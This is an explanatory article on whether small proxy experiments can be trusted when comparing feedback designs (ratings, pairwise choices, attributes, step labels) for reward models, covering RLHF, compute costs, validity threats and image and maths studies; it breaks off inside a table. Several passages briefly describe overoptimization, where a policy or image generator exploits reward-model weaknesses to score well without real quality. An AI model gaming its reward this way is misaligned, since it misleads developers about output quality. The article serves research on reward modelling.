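# How far small experiments can be trusted when comparing feedback designs for reward models

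## Why feedback designs are compared in small experiments

A reward model is a machine-learning model that gives a number for how good another model's output is, such as an answer to a question or a picture for a caption. Developers train reward models on feedback, much of it from people and some from other AI systems, and then use the scores to steer a generative model towards outputs that people like. This is useful where nobody can write down a formula for quality. For example, most people can read two letters of condolence and pick the better one, but a program can't check whether the tone is right the way it can check a sum.

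Annotators can rate outputs one at a time, choose between two of them, grade several qualities separately or mark each step of an argument. A *feedback design* specifies what feedback to ask annotators for, how much to collect, and on which outputs. Developers want to know which design leads to the best generative model, but they can rarely test this directly, because they would have to train a large model many times. Researchers therefore compare designs in smaller experiments, though it is often unclear whether the results hold at full scale.

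### From feedback to a finished model

Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides the basic procedure into three steps. Developers start with a language model that can already follow a user's questions. They then collect judgements on outputs and fit a reward model to those judgements. Finally, the language model generates new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. People in the field call this last step, and often the whole procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), and they call the language model the *policy*.

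The reward model is usually also a language model, with a small extra layer that converts the model's internal state at the end of the text into a single number, the score. Training it involves processing existing text rather than generating new text, which lowers the cost considerably.

Best-of-n sampling is a way to use the scores that takes less compute. The policy produces n outputs for the same prompt, and the developer keeps the one with the highest score. If four answers score 0.3, 1.9, −0.5 and 1.1, the user sees the second. The policy's weights never change, and the procedure can shift the outputs only up to a limit that depends on n alone. RLHF has no such built-in limit. Since the reward model only approximates what people want, training the policy hard enough against it produces outputs that score well for bad reasons, such as answers that grow longer without getting better. This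 is called *overoptimization*, where true quality falls while the score keeps rising. Developers control it with a penalty for straying too far from the policy they started with.

### What annotators supply

Most reward models learn from pairwise choices, through a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the scores of two answers to the same prompt. The formula gives the probability that an annotator prefers A:

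P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Training adjusts the reward model to make the annotators' actual choices as probable as possible, which amounts to minimising this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

loss = −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

If the chosen answer scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the probability is σ(1) = 0.73 and the loss is 0.31. If the annotator had chosen the other answer, the loss would be 1.31.

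Ratings call for a different loss. The simplest is the squared difference between the score and the rating s:

loss = (r(A) − s)²

If an annotator gives an answer 4 out of 5 and the reward model's score is 3.5, the loss is 0.25.

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score changes nothing, whereas the squared error also depends on their level. If one annotator rates everything a point higher than her colleagues do, her ratings pull the reward model's scores upwards on whatever she happened to read, even though her pairwise choices would look just like theirs. But her ratings also record that one answer beat another by 5 to 2 and a third beat a fourth by 4 to 3, while a plain pairwise choice records each of these as one win. So there are reasons to favour either design before anyone runs an experiment.

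Pairwise choice is far from the only alternative to ratings. Metz, Lindner and colleagues (2024), in *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning*, surveyed 141 papers on the ways people can teach machines, and they regard pairwise comparison as a very limited form of feedback. One of their running examples is a household robot, whose new owners might prefer to show it where the cups go. The main designs are these:

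| Feedback design | What the annotator does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Grades one output | 4 out of 5: correct and clear |
| Binary label | Approves or disapproves | Thumbs down on a chatbot's reply |
| Pairwise choice | Picks the better of two outputs | B over A |
| Graded comparison | Picks one and states by how much | "B much better", on a five-point scale with a tie in the middle |
| Ranking | Puts several outputs in order | C, A, D, B |
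| Attribute scores | Grades several qualities separately | Accuracy 5, clarity 2, tone 4 |
| Outcome label | Marks the final answer right or wrong | "x = 7" is wrong |
| Step labels | Marks each step of the reasoning | Steps 1 to 3 correct, step 4 wrong |
| Local marks | Points to the words or regions at fault | Highlights the one sentence with a false date |
| Comment or correction | Writes what is wrong, or repairs it | "Cut the second paragraph" |
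| Demonstration | Does the task | Puts the cups on the right shelf |

The feedback annotators give can differ from the data the reward model learns from. Lambert reports that developers who collect graded comparisons usually discard the grades and keep only which answer won. Developers also turn ratings into pairs. UltraFeedback, for example, paired the highest-rated answer to each prompt with a lower-rated one chosen at random. Meta's Llama 2 team tried to keep some of the lost information by subtracting a margin inside the Bradley-Terry loss, so that the chosen answer had to outscore the other by more when annotators strongly preferred it. For answers rated 5 and 2, the margin could be 3, which would raise the loss at a score gap of 1 from 0.31 to 2.13. The team dropped the margin for Llama 3 after seeing its benefit shrink at larger scale.

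An experimenter who collects ratings, derives pairs from them and trains a reward model on each version has compared two losses on one set of judgements. Because no annotator compared two answers side by side, the result does not directly show whether to ask annotators for ratings or pairwise choices.

A feedback design also includes the choice of outputs to judge. Lambert describes a common assumption among developers that feedback works best on outputs from the model they are training, or a close relative, because different models write differently. If that is right, feedback on a small model's outputs differs somewhat from feedback on a large model's outputs, even when annotators receive identical instructions.

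### The price of a direct comparison

Suppose a researcher wants to compare six feedback designs. The best design for 5,000 judgements may not be the best for 100,000, so she tries four data sizes. Training results also depend on chance, such as the order of the data, so she repeats each run with three random seeds. She must then train 6 × 4 × 3 = 72 reward models. To see how each design affects the policy, she must also train a policy with each reward model, which adds another 72 training runs.

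The number of seeds is hard to reduce. Lambert reproduces measurements of how much benchmark scores vary across repeated tests of the same model, made by the team behind Olmo 3, a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. On AlpacaEval, a test of chat quality, the standard deviation was 1.24 points. With three runs per design, that noise alone gives the difference between two designs a standard error of about one point, and variation from training adds to it. Such an experiment could not reliably detect a true gap of one point.

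Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) report the compute used at every stage of their work on *RewardBench 2*, a benchmark for reward models. Running the benchmark on a reward model with eight billion parameters took about eight minutes. Training such a reward model took 64 GPU-hours for each pass through the data, where a GPU-hour is the use of one graphics processor for an hour. Training a policy of the same size against a reward model, with the reinforcement-learning algorithm PPO, took two days on 16 GPUs, or 768 GPU-hours. Unsurprisingly, they trained around 120 reward models of this size but ran only 17 PPO experiments. The researcher's 72 runs would take 55,296 GPU-hours, about as much as the entire *RewardBench 2* project.

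Eight billion parameters is small by the standards of 2026. *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) measured the computation used to build Olmo 3, whose larger version has 32 billion. The final preference-tuning and reinforcement-learning runs for the 32-billion reasoning model used 96,561 GPU-hours. Repeating them 72 times would take just under 7 million GPU-hours, while the whole Olmo 3 family, including all its experiments and failed runs, took 8.34 million. At two dollars per GPU-hour, the price the models' technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), uses for its own estimate, the 72 runs would cost roughly 14 million dollars, compared with 111,000 dollars at the scale of the PPO experiments.

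The larger figure is a guide to the cost of reinforcement learning at that size, but only indirectly to the cost of RLHF, because Olmo 3 was trained with automatic checks of correctness instead of a learned reward model. Reasoning models are also unusually expensive to train. The ordinary instruction-following variant with 32 billion parameters took 7,128 GPU-hours after its training split from the reasoning model's, which would bring the cost of 72 runs down to about a million dollars. Morrison and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to generating outputs during training. The reasoning model's answers averaged over 10,000 tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), and producing them consumed 87 per cent of the energy in this phase. Training a reward model avoids this step because the model reads each output in its dataset a few times at most, whereas a policy in reinforcement learning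 has to generate new outputs at every update.

Annotation adds to the cost. Lambert estimates that a serious collection of human preference data costs hundreds of thousands or millions of dollars, and comparing six designs requires six such collections.

Rich laboratories, like universities, decide most things in small experiments because they can afford only a few full-scale runs. Morrison and colleagues found that between 91 and 93 per cent of the reinforcement-learning compute for Olmo 3 went into development, including reward design, and the rest into the final runs. Lambert estimates that working out a recipe easily takes 10 to 100 times the compute of the last few runs. He recalls that the team behind Tülu 3, an earlier set of open models, ran roughly a thousand or more experiments with seven-billion-parameter models before it had its final model.

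Researchers save resources by replacing parts of the experiment. They can use a smaller policy, or use a language model as the annotator. They can treat the scores of a large reward model, called a *gold* reward model, as the truth and use them to label data for smaller reward models. They can also freeze most of the reward model and train only a thin layer on top. Some use best-of-n sampling instead of reinforcement learning, or leave out the policy and test the reward model on a benchmark. A *small-scale proxy experiment* makes one or more of these replacements, and the *target setting* is the full-scale training run to which the researcher wants to apply the result.

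### Treatment effects and four kinds of validity

Each replacement rests on an assumption. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, offer a way of sorting these assumptions, which they adapt from the methodology of the social sciences. They start from the idea of a training recipe, written ψ, which covers everything about a training run that the developer controls: architecture, data, optimiser, random seeds and so on. A treatment, a, is a change to the recipe. An outcome, y, is whatever one wants to improve. The effect of the treatment is then a difference between two averages:

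τ(a, y; ψ) = E[y(a) | ψ] − E[y(∅) | ψ]

The first term is the expected outcome under the recipe with the treatment, and the second is the expected outcome under the unchanged recipe, which serves as the control. The ideal experiment trains many models each way and subtracts the control group's average outcome from the treated group's. Because τ depends on the recipe, the treatment and the outcome, an experiment that changes any of these may measure a different quantity.

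Small experiments replace the model, treatment or outcome of interest with one that takes less compute. A *proxy model* comes from a scaled-down recipe, with fewer parameters or less training. A *proxy treatment* stands in for the change of interest. König and colleagues give the example of research on whether language models leak private data. The concern is data that appears once, early in a long training run, but researchers often test for leaks by fine-tuning a finished model on the data several times. Repetition makes a model memorise more, so these experiments tend to overstate the leak. A *proxy outcome* is a substitute measurement, such as an estimate of a benchmark score from a small subset of its questions. Such estimates fail for the most capable models, which are the ones developers care about most.

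An experiment can go wrong in four ways. It lacks *statistical validity* if its estimate is too noisy to hold up with more runs. It lacks *internal validity* if something else that varied with the treatment could have produced the difference. It lacks *external validity* if the effect under the small recipe differs from the effect under the target recipe. It lacks *construct validity* if the treatment or outcome in the experiment is not the one the question is about.

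In their analysis, proxy models mainly threaten external validity. They leave the treatment and the outcome unchanged, and because small models take little compute, the researcher can run a controlled experiment with many repetitions. Proxy treatments and proxy outcomes mainly threaten construct validity. They keep the target model, so the results don't have to be extrapolated across scale, but the experiment may be measuring the wrong thing. A study that combines strategies takes on the threats of each.

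Suppose a company plans to train an assistant with 70 billion parameters by RLHF and has to choose between collecting pairwise choices and ratings from 1 to 5. Pairwise choices are the control and ratings the treatment. The outcome is the share of prompts on which human judges prefer the assistant's answer to a fixed competitor's. Suppose also that the full experiment, which nobody will run, would give 61 per cent with pairwise choices and 58 per cent with ratings, so that τ is −3 points. The company's researchers instead run a smaller experiment that they can afford. They take a policy with one billion parameters, generate both kinds of feedback with a language model, and use each resulting reward model to pick the best of 16 outputs. They then use a gold reward model to measure how often the picks beat the competitor's answers.

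Researchers can control statistical validity by adding seeds until the error is small. Internal validity takes some discipline. If they spend a week tuning the learning rate for ratings and no time tuning it for pairwise choices, or give one design more data, they will measure the effect of the tuning or the data instead of the effect of the feedback design.

External validity is harder to establish. A small policy produces answers of very uneven quality, and a five-point scale separates them well. A large policy might produce answers that nearly all deserve a 4 or a 5. Ratings would then barely distinguish them, while an annotator could still choose between two good answers shown side by side. In that case, ratings could work better than comparisons at one billion parameters but worse at 70 billion, and running more seeds at one billion would not reveal the reversal. König and colleagues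 argue that experiments with proxy models cannot show on their own that their results carry over to larger scales, and that checking this requires larger experiments.

The simulated annotator raises a question of construct validity. People tire, and their sense of what counts as a 4 drifts over an afternoon. A language model that processes each answer separately doesn't drift this way. Replacing people with a model may therefore improve the consistency of ratings more than that of choices, which would make ratings look better than they would with human annotators. The gold reward model could bias the result toward choices if it was trained on pairwise choices.

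Best-of-16 is hard to classify. If the use of the reward model counts as part of the recipe, then replacing reinforcement learning with best-of-n changes the recipe and threatens external validity. If best-of-n is seen as a quick way to measure how good a reward model is, it is a proxy outcome and threatens construct validity. König and colleagues acknowledge that the line between the two can be blurry. Either way, the company needs to know whether the design that wins under mild selection among 16 outputs also wins when training optimizes much more strongly for the scores.

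### Getting the order right

In the framework's formal version, a proxy recipe is externally valid only if the effect under it equals the effect under the target recipe, and the conditions for proxy treatments and outcomes are also equalities. Hardly any small experiment will meet that standard. But choosing a feedback design depends only on which design performs better, so it is enough for the effect to have the same sign in both settings.

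In the invented case the true effect is −3 points, meaning that pairwise choices beat ratings by 3. Suppose one small experiment puts pairwise choices ahead by 9 points and another puts ratings ahead by 1. The second estimate is closer to the true effect, off by 4 points rather than 6, but it leads the company to the wrong design while the first leads it to the right one. With six designs there are 15 pairs to compare, and researchers call the share of pairs on which the small and larger experiments have the same winner *decision accuracy*. If the goal is only to find the best design, the small experiment can get some pairs wrong without harm, for example by swapping fourth and fifth place.

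The weaker requirement can still fail when one method improves faster at first but levels off at a lower ceiling than another. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) compared methods of reinforcement learning for language models in more than 400,000 GPU-hours of experiments. It describes each method by a curve that rises with compute and levels off, with one number setting the ceiling and others setting how fast the method approaches it. In an invented example, method X has a ceiling of 50 per cent and reaches half of it after 100 GPU-hours, while method Y has a ceiling of 60 per cent and reaches half of it after 400. On a simple version of the curve, X leads by 33 per cent to 20 after 200 GPU-hours, but Y leads by 55 to 49 after 4,000. Khatri and colleagues did find methods that looked better with small amounts of compute and fell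 behind with large amounts. Such a *rank reversal* is the failure that matters most when choosing between designs.

Khatri and colleagues compared training algorithms, using automatically checked mathematics problems as the source of reward, so their experiments do not show that feedback designs reverse in this way. Their method of extrapolation might still carry over. For stable methods, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run closely predicted the result at 100,000. A researcher who measures each feedback design at several scales and extrapolates the curves has a better chance of identifying the one that works best at larger scale than one who compares them at a single point.

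Knowing which design ranks higher is also enough to choose between them only when they cost the same. If a pairwise choice takes an annotator twice as long as a rating, a fair comparison gives both designs the same number of paid hours. A company that instead compares 10,000 judgements of each kind, and finds pairwise choices ahead, still has to decide whether the lead is worth double the annotation bill, so it needs to know how large the lead will be in the target setting.

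## Coarse and fine-grained feedback for image generators

*Coarse* feedback is a single overall judgement of a picture, such as a rating of 2 out of 4. It doesn't show what is wrong with the picture, which may have dull colours or an owl with three legs. For *fine-grained* feedback, annotators grade several qualities separately or mark where the faults are. This gives the reward model more to learn from but usually takes longer. In *Beyond Thumbs Up/Down*, Collins, Kim and colleagues (2024) asked whether the extra detail leads to better reward models for text-to-image generators. They relied on small experiments and acknowledge that the size of the gap between these and full-scale training is unknown.

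### The precedent in text

Fine-grained feedback had recently done well in text. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained T5-large, a language model with under a billion parameters, to answer questions in a short paragraph using supplied passages. They first trained it on 1,000 human-written answers, then had the same group of workers give both coarse and fine-grained feedback on about 2,800 other questions. For coarse feedback, workers compared four answers to each question in pairs. For fine-grained feedback, they marked every irrelevant or repetitive stretch in one answer, every stretch with a wrong or unverifiable fact, and any missing information. Each task took about six minutes per question.

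Wu and colleagues used the fine-grained feedback to train three reward models, one for each type of error. Suppose the policy writes two short sentences, both relevant, and the second is false. With their weights, it receives 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8 after the first sentence and 0.3 − 0.5 = −0.2 after the second, plus a completeness score at the end. Under coarse feedback, it receives only one number, after the last word, and has to learn by trial and error which sentence lowered it.

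The policy trained on fine-grained feedback made fewer errors of all three types than the one trained on preferences. But this measure favours the fine-grained policy, because the judges counted the same kinds of error that its reward models had learned to detect. Overall quality is a more neutral test. On 200 test questions, judges preferred the fine-grained policy's answer 61 times (30.5 per cent) and the other policy's 49 times (24.5 per cent), and called the rest a tie. In 110 flips of a fair coin, a split at least that uneven would occur about three times in ten.

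The coarse reward model was also weak, agreeing with human preferences on only 57.2 per cent of pairs, where guessing would give 50. The model for completeness reached 70.9 per cent on a narrower question. Wu and colleagues take the low agreement as a sign that overall comparisons of long answers are ambiguous, in which case the feedback design would be the cause. But a larger reward model might have learned more from the same comparisons.

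In a separate experiment on toxic language, they isolated the timing of the reward. They trained GPT-2 large, a model of similar size, with an existing toxicity detector that scored the text either once at the end or after every sentence. Scoring each sentence lowered the toxicity measure from 0.130 to 0.081. Since the detector was the same both times, the gain came from locating the problem within the text. In the question-answering experiment, fine-grained feedback differed from coarse feedback in several ways at once, because it added error categories and locations and used absolute marks instead of comparisons.

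### Predicting people's ratings of images

Collins and colleagues tested only the categories. They started with about 5,000 images that DALL-E and Stable Diffusion had generated from about 1,300 prompts. Nine people had rated each image from 1 to 4 for how well it would serve a particular purpose (a phone background, a T-shirt or a presentation slide). Collins and colleagues averaged each image's ratings and used a threshold to label it good or bad. This label was both the coarse feedback and what every reward model had to predict.

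The fine-grained feedback consisted of twelve attributes, all graded automatically. PaLI, a model that answers questions about pictures, graded eight attributes of image quality, such as whether the image was distorted, photorealistic, bright or funny. The other four measured how well the image matched the prompt in its objects, their properties, actions and relations. These were graded using VQ², a method that turns a prompt into questions and checks each answer against the image. For a prompt about a black apple and a green backpack, one question might be what colour the backpack is.

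Both kinds of reward model received the same input x, a list of numbers that existing models had computed from the image and the prompt. Collins and colleagues kept these *embeddings* frozen, so training never changed them. The coarse model was a small neural network h that went straight to the score. The fine-grained model was a *concept bottleneck*, which first predicts the attributes and then combines them:

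coarse: score = h(x)

fine-grained: a = f(x), then score = σ(w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₁₂a₁₂ + b)

In an invented example with two attributes and b = 0, an image gets 0.9 for photorealism and 0.2 for distortion. With weights of 1.5 and −2, the sum is 0.95 and the score is σ(0.95) = 0.72. A reader can see from these numbers why the image scored well. But two images with the same attribute values must get the same score, even if one is appealing in a way that everyone notices but no attribute describes.

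Collins and colleagues measured accuracy by ROC-AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen good image outscores a randomly chosen bad one. The coarse model predicted held-out ratings better than the fine-grained model when both were trained on the same number of images, although they had expected attributes to help most when training images were scarce. The coarse model's advantage was larger when both models had the same budget. They assumed that each attribute costs as much to collect as an overall rating, so a budget for 1,200 ratings would cover at most 100 images with all twelve attributes.

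That assumption probably overstates how long fine-grained feedback takes. In a later part of the study, people took 52.7 seconds on average to choose the better of two images overall. Their times for the eight quality attributes add up to 186 seconds, which is 3.5 times as long, not eight. Using a more realistic ratio would narrow the gap in annotation time but wouldn't reverse the result, because the coarse model was ahead even before accounting for annotation time.

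### A vote between the two reward models

A reward model that predicts old ratings well may not improve a generator, so Collins and colleagues also tried a version of best-of-n sampling. They produced new images with a model similar to Stable Diffusion and scored them with both the coarse reward model and the twelve-attribute one. They then selected 194 pairs in which the two reward models strongly disagreed about which image was better. Three people judged each pair without knowing which reward model had scored which image higher, and they could answer "unsure".

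The coarse model's advantage disappeared. People chose its top-scoring image in 25.6 per cent of votes and the fine-grained model's top-scoring image in 24.9 per cent, and were unsure in 49.5 per cent. Collins and colleagues infer that the difference between the reward models is smaller on new images than the accuracy scores had suggested.

However, the vote was too small to show that the two are equally good. Suppose people who have a preference really do choose one model's images 55 per cent of the time. To distinguish this from an even split, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference, a researcher needs this many decisive votes:

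n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.55 × 0.45)) / (0.55 − 0.50)]² ≈ 780

The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of detection. If half the answers are "unsure", she needs about 1,550 votes. Collins and colleagues collected 3 × 194 = 582. About 294 of those were decisive, with 149 for the coarse model and 145 for the other. With 294 decisive votes, they would have missed a true 55-to-45 preference about 60 per cent of the time. The smallest preference they could have detected reliably was about 58 to 42.

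The 95 per cent confidence interval for the coarse model's share of decisive votes runs from 45 to 56 per cent. The real uncertainty is somewhat larger, because the calculation treats votes as independent, but people who look at the same two images tend to agree. Selecting pairs on which the reward models disagreed did make the test more sensitive. In ordinary best-of-n sampling, the two models would often select the same image, so any difference in the average quality of their picks would be smaller.

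The attribute questions don't resolve the matter. Collins and colleagues report strong signals only for distortion and brightness. On distortion, people picked the coarse model's image as the more distorted one in 36.9 per cent of votes and the other in 31.8 per cent. If this question also drew 582 votes, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in seven. For most attributes, people were usually unsure (98.6 per cent of the time for "funny"), which is a reason to be wary of asking about attributes that rarely distinguish the images.

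The text and image results conflict less than they appear to. The fine-grained policy of Wu and colleagues won 55 per cent of decisive judgements, with a confidence interval from 46 to 65. The fine-grained reward model of Collins and colleagues won 49 per cent, with an interval from 44 to 55. A true preference of 54 per cent for fine-grained feedback would be consistent with both results. Collecting more votes would have taken fairly little labour, since 1,550 judgements at 52.7 seconds each come to about 23 hours.

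### A target made of known attributes

Collins and colleagues could not tell why the attributes had failed to help, partly because they didn't know what the raters had been looking for. They therefore replaced the raters with a small decision tree that labelled each image good or bad. The tree used PaLI's answers about the image to check whether it was photorealistic, then visually compelling, then chaotic. The reward models had to predict this label from the image alone.

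A bottleneck model with the three attributes from the tree did better than a coarse model trained on the tree's labels. Adding the remaining quality attributes made little difference. A bottleneck model with only the remaining attributes did far worse than the coarse model, even though some of them were close substitutes for the three. Its learned weights show that it relied on "captivating", for example, in place of "visually compelling".

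This result helps explain why fine-grained feedback lost on human ratings. It won here even with the bottleneck and the frozen embeddings, so they can't be the whole reason for that loss. The choice of attributes and the quality of PaLI's and VQ²'s answers are now more likely causes. But the collapse with the wrong attributes depends heavily on the bottleneck, which computes the final score from those attributes. A network that predicted the overall label directly, and the attributes as a side task, could learn to ignore the useless ones. Collins and colleagues did not train such a network, but they mention other model structures as future work.

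The experiment's conditions were also unusually favorable to fine-grained feedback. The attributes in the tree fully determined the label, and PaLI supplied both the annotations and the ground truth, so the two never disagreed. With people, a developer would first have to find out which attributes matter, and these may differ between users. Even so, no reward model came close to predicting the tree perfectly. Collins and colleagues suspect that the embeddings had lost some of the necessary information.

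### How each substitution could mislead

The two experiments replaced a good deal of what a developer would do in practice:

| What a developer would use | What Collins and colleagues used | Wrong verdict it could produce |
|---|---|---|
| Attribute scores from people | Answers from PaLI and VQ² | Fine-grained feedback looks worse than it is, because the reward model learns their mistakes |
| The best available model for each kind of feedback | A bottleneck for attributes, a direct network for overall ratings | Fine-grained feedback looks worse, because the bottleneck discards whatever the attributes miss |
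| A reward model whose every layer can learn | Small networks on frozen embeddings | Fine-grained feedback looks worse, if the embeddings blur the details that the attributes describe |
| Ratings for the user and purpose at hand | An average over nine ratings for different purposes | Fine-grained feedback looks useless, though it could help to serve different tastes |
| Measured annotation costs | An equal price for every attribute | Coarse feedback looks like a better bargain than it is |
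| Human preferences with unknown causes | A decision tree over PaLI's answers | Fine-grained feedback looks better, because the attributes are complete and free of error |
| A generator trained against the reward model | Votes on pairs of images from an untrained one | The designs look equal, though one would pull ahead or go wrong under training |

In the experiment with human ratings, most of these work against fine-grained feedback. For example, Collins and colleagues took the image embeddings from the first layer of the LAION aesthetics model, because the usual features captured aesthetic qualities poorly. That layer was trained to help predict a single overall beauty score, so its embeddings may have suited the coarse reward model better than a model that had to detect distortion or chaos.

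The experiment tested feedback from PaLI, which König and colleagues would call a proxy treatment. A larger generator or more training images would not fix that. The missing training run is a separate problem. The generator never changed, so the votes provide no evidence on whether twelve attribute predictors are more or less prone to overoptimization than one overall score.

Collins and colleagues rightly conclude only that fine-grained feedback may not help immediately in at least one setting. The possible reasons they list are the choice of model, the embeddings, the accuracy of the simulated feedback, the choice of attributes and the small amount of fine-tuning. Their result is enough to refute the idea that more detail always helps, but not enough to justify a developer rejecting attribute scores from people.

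### Generators trained on attributes and regions

Several groups have since trained image generators on fine-grained rewards. *VisionReward* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) has the closest design. Its reward model also combines attributes with linear weights, but its labels came from people. They answered detailed questions about 48,000 images, such as whether the hands were correct or the lighting beautiful, which gave about 3 million yes-or-no labels. Xu and colleagues then fitted the weights to 44,000 human choices between images.

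The researchers used the attribute model to select pairs of images and trained SDXL, a version of Stable Diffusion, to favour the better image in each pair. For comparison, they also trained SDXL on a similar number of pairs selected by HPSv2, a reward model trained on overall preferences, and on human choices from a public dataset called Pick-a-Pic. Human judges liked the generator trained with the attribute model best.

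This seems to contradict what Collins and colleagues found, but the two reward models differed in their underlying networks and training data as well as their feedback. The attribute model also applied a stricter rule, accepting a pair only if one image was at least as good as the other on every dimension. Unlike the other two sets of pairs, the Pick-a-Pic pairs were not newly generated by SDXL.

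On the test set that accompanies HPSv2's training data, HPSv2 agreed with people 83.3 per cent of the time and the attribute model 81.7 per cent. On new SDXL images, excluding pairs that people had judged equal, the attribute model led by 59.5 to 55.6 per cent. Collins and colleagues also found the coarse model ahead on familiar images, but no clear winner on new ones. A developer who chose a reward model by its accuracy on familiar images would have picked HPSv2, but the judges preferred the generator trained with the attribute model.

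Xu and colleagues also ran a cleaner comparison on video, in which only the method of selecting training pairs differed. They trained a video generator twice with the same reward model and about 5,000 pairs each time. Selecting pairs by total score raised the average reward from 4.303 to 4.515, but the videos matched their prompts slightly less well than before. Selecting pairs in which one video was at least as good as the other on every dimension raised the reward to 4.573 and improved the match. Keeping the dimensions separate therefore worked better than adding them up, but the reward model used in training also scored the results, and no people judged the videos.

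Other studies concern the location of faults. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ImageDoctor*, used a dataset in which people had given 16,000 training images four scores each and marked the faulty regions. They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 with several rewards and measured the results with ImageReward, an automatic model of human preferences:

| Reward used in training | ImageReward score |
|---|---|
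| None (original generator) | 0.818 |
| PickScore, from overall preferences | 1.002 |
| RichHF, scores only | 0.879 |
| ImageDoctor, scores only | 1.029 |
| ImageDoctor, scores and marked regions | 1.100 |

RichHF and ImageDoctor were trained on the same human annotations, yet the gap between them is 0.150, more than twice the 0.071 gained by adding the marked regions. A researcher using RichHF as the reward model would conclude that coarse feedback beats attribute scores, while one using ImageDoctor would conclude the opposite. This supports Collins and colleagues' suspicion that their result depended on the reward model as well as the feedback. Automatic scores like these can also favour a generator whose images merely suit the scorer, so human votes might rank the rewards differently.

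Xing, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Focus-N-Fix*, four of whom had also worked on the study by Collins and colleagues, used regions to limit the side effects of training. Tuning an image generator for one quality, such as safety, can alter the whole picture or damage other qualities. They took Stable Diffusion 1.4 and added a penalty for changing anything outside the region at fault:

objective = reward − β × (size of the changes outside the marked region)

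They report improvements inside the marked regions with little or no harm to other qualities, and human evaluation supports these findings. Some of that benefit could come simply from limiting changes, since a penalty on changes anywhere in the picture would also keep the new picture close to the old one.

*CAST* (Yu and Lu, 2026) included a control for a similar problem. Yu and Lu trained FLUX.2-dev and Qwen-Image-2512, two of the strongest open image generators, on prompts made of separate checkable facts, such as "five striped monkeys in front of three pink cows". A vision-language model scored each fact. If one image has the right number of monkeys in the wrong place and another has the wrong number in the right place, their total scores may be equal, so a single reward would not distinguish them. Yu and Lu instead kept the scores separate and applied each one to the part of the image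 it concerned.

On FLUX.2-dev, training with the total reward raised the score on GenEval 2, a benchmark of such facts, from 83.16 to 84.54. Training with separate scores raised it to 85.12 without locations and 85.95 with them. When Yu and Lu shuffled the locations, so that each score applied to the wrong part of the image, the result fell to 85.00. The gain from adding locations therefore came from the location information, and not just from the more complicated training method. The error margins were around 0.1 to 0.2, but they cover only repeated sampling from each trained generator, so a second training run could differ by more.

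This experiment resembles the decision-tree one, but uses a real generator instead of the held-out test. The attributes that define success were again known in advance, and fine-grained feedback again did better. The result does not settle the question about human ratings. Yu and Lu compared GenEval 2 with PickScore on pairs of images made from the same prompts, and the two metrics favoured the same image only 52.5 to 56.7 per cent of the time, depending on the generator. An image can be correct in every detail and people may still like it less. The same vision-language model also produced the scores for both training and evaluation, so the benchmark cannot reveal errors that this model makes consistently.

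Yu and Lu found one reason why a comparison on older images might not carry over to newer ones. PickScore gave nearly all images from four recent generators a high score, with a standard deviation below 5 per cent of the mean. Training against an overall preference reward produced no consistent improvement. Their training algorithm rescales the scores within each group of images, so a narrow spread alone need not do harm, but it does if the remaining differences are mostly noise. Coarse feedback could then work well for the images that Collins and colleagues used and poorly for those from a better generator.

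Finer rewards can also make overoptimization worse. *DenseGRPO* (2026) rewarded each step of image generation instead of only the finished picture. When the reward was for correct objects and counts, accuracy rose, but image quality sometimes declined. The paper attributes the decline to the more precise signal, which lets the generator exploit the reward model's weaknesses more effectively. Voting on images from an unchanged generator would not reveal this problem.

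None of these studies collected overall ratings and attribute scores from the same people on the same images, trained one generator on each type of feedback, and asked people to judge the results. Computing time is no longer a strong reason to avoid such an experiment. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* (2025) reports 16 GPU-hours to adapt Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 32 for SDXL. Yu and Lu's runs took about 33 GPU-hours each, though they were short and adjusted only a small set of added weights. At that rate, the 72 runs in the earlier six-design example would take about 2,400 GPU-hours. Human votes on all 15 pairs of designs, at 1,550 votes per pair, would add about 340 hours of work.

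## Step-by-step and final-answer feedback in mathematics

Mathematics is a cleaner test of detailed feedback than pictures, because a solution divides into steps and most steps are either right or wrong. *Outcome supervision* trains the reward model on one label per solution, which records whether the final answer is correct, while *process supervision* trains it on a label for every step. A program can easily check final answers against a key, but step labels normally require a person who can follow the argument.

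Suppose three notebooks cost 4 euros each and a voucher takes 2 euros off. One solution reads "3 × 4 = 14, and 14 − 2 = 10". The two errors cancel, so the final answer is right and the outcome label is "correct". Another solution reads "3 × 4 = 12, and 12 − 2 = 9". Its outcome label is "incorrect", and the reward model has to learn from many such examples that the error is in the subtraction. Step labels would show that the first solution contains errors and that the second goes wrong at the subtraction.

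### A near tie on grade-school problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022), Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind compared step-by-step (process) and final-answer (outcome) feedback on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, using a language model with 70 billion parameters. For the outcome reward model, they drew 96 solutions to each of 7,118 training problems and checked the answers automatically, producing about 680,000 labelled solutions. For the process reward model, people read solutions next to a reference and marked the first major mistake. Steps before the mistake were labelled correct, and all steps from the mistake onward were labelled incorrect. Removing unreliable labels left 1,560 solutions with 9,856 step labels.

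At test time the policy wrote 96 solutions to each problem, and a vote or a reward model chose among them:

| How the policy learned | What chose the answer | Wrong final answers | Right answers with faulty reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| From final answers alone | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Imitating human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
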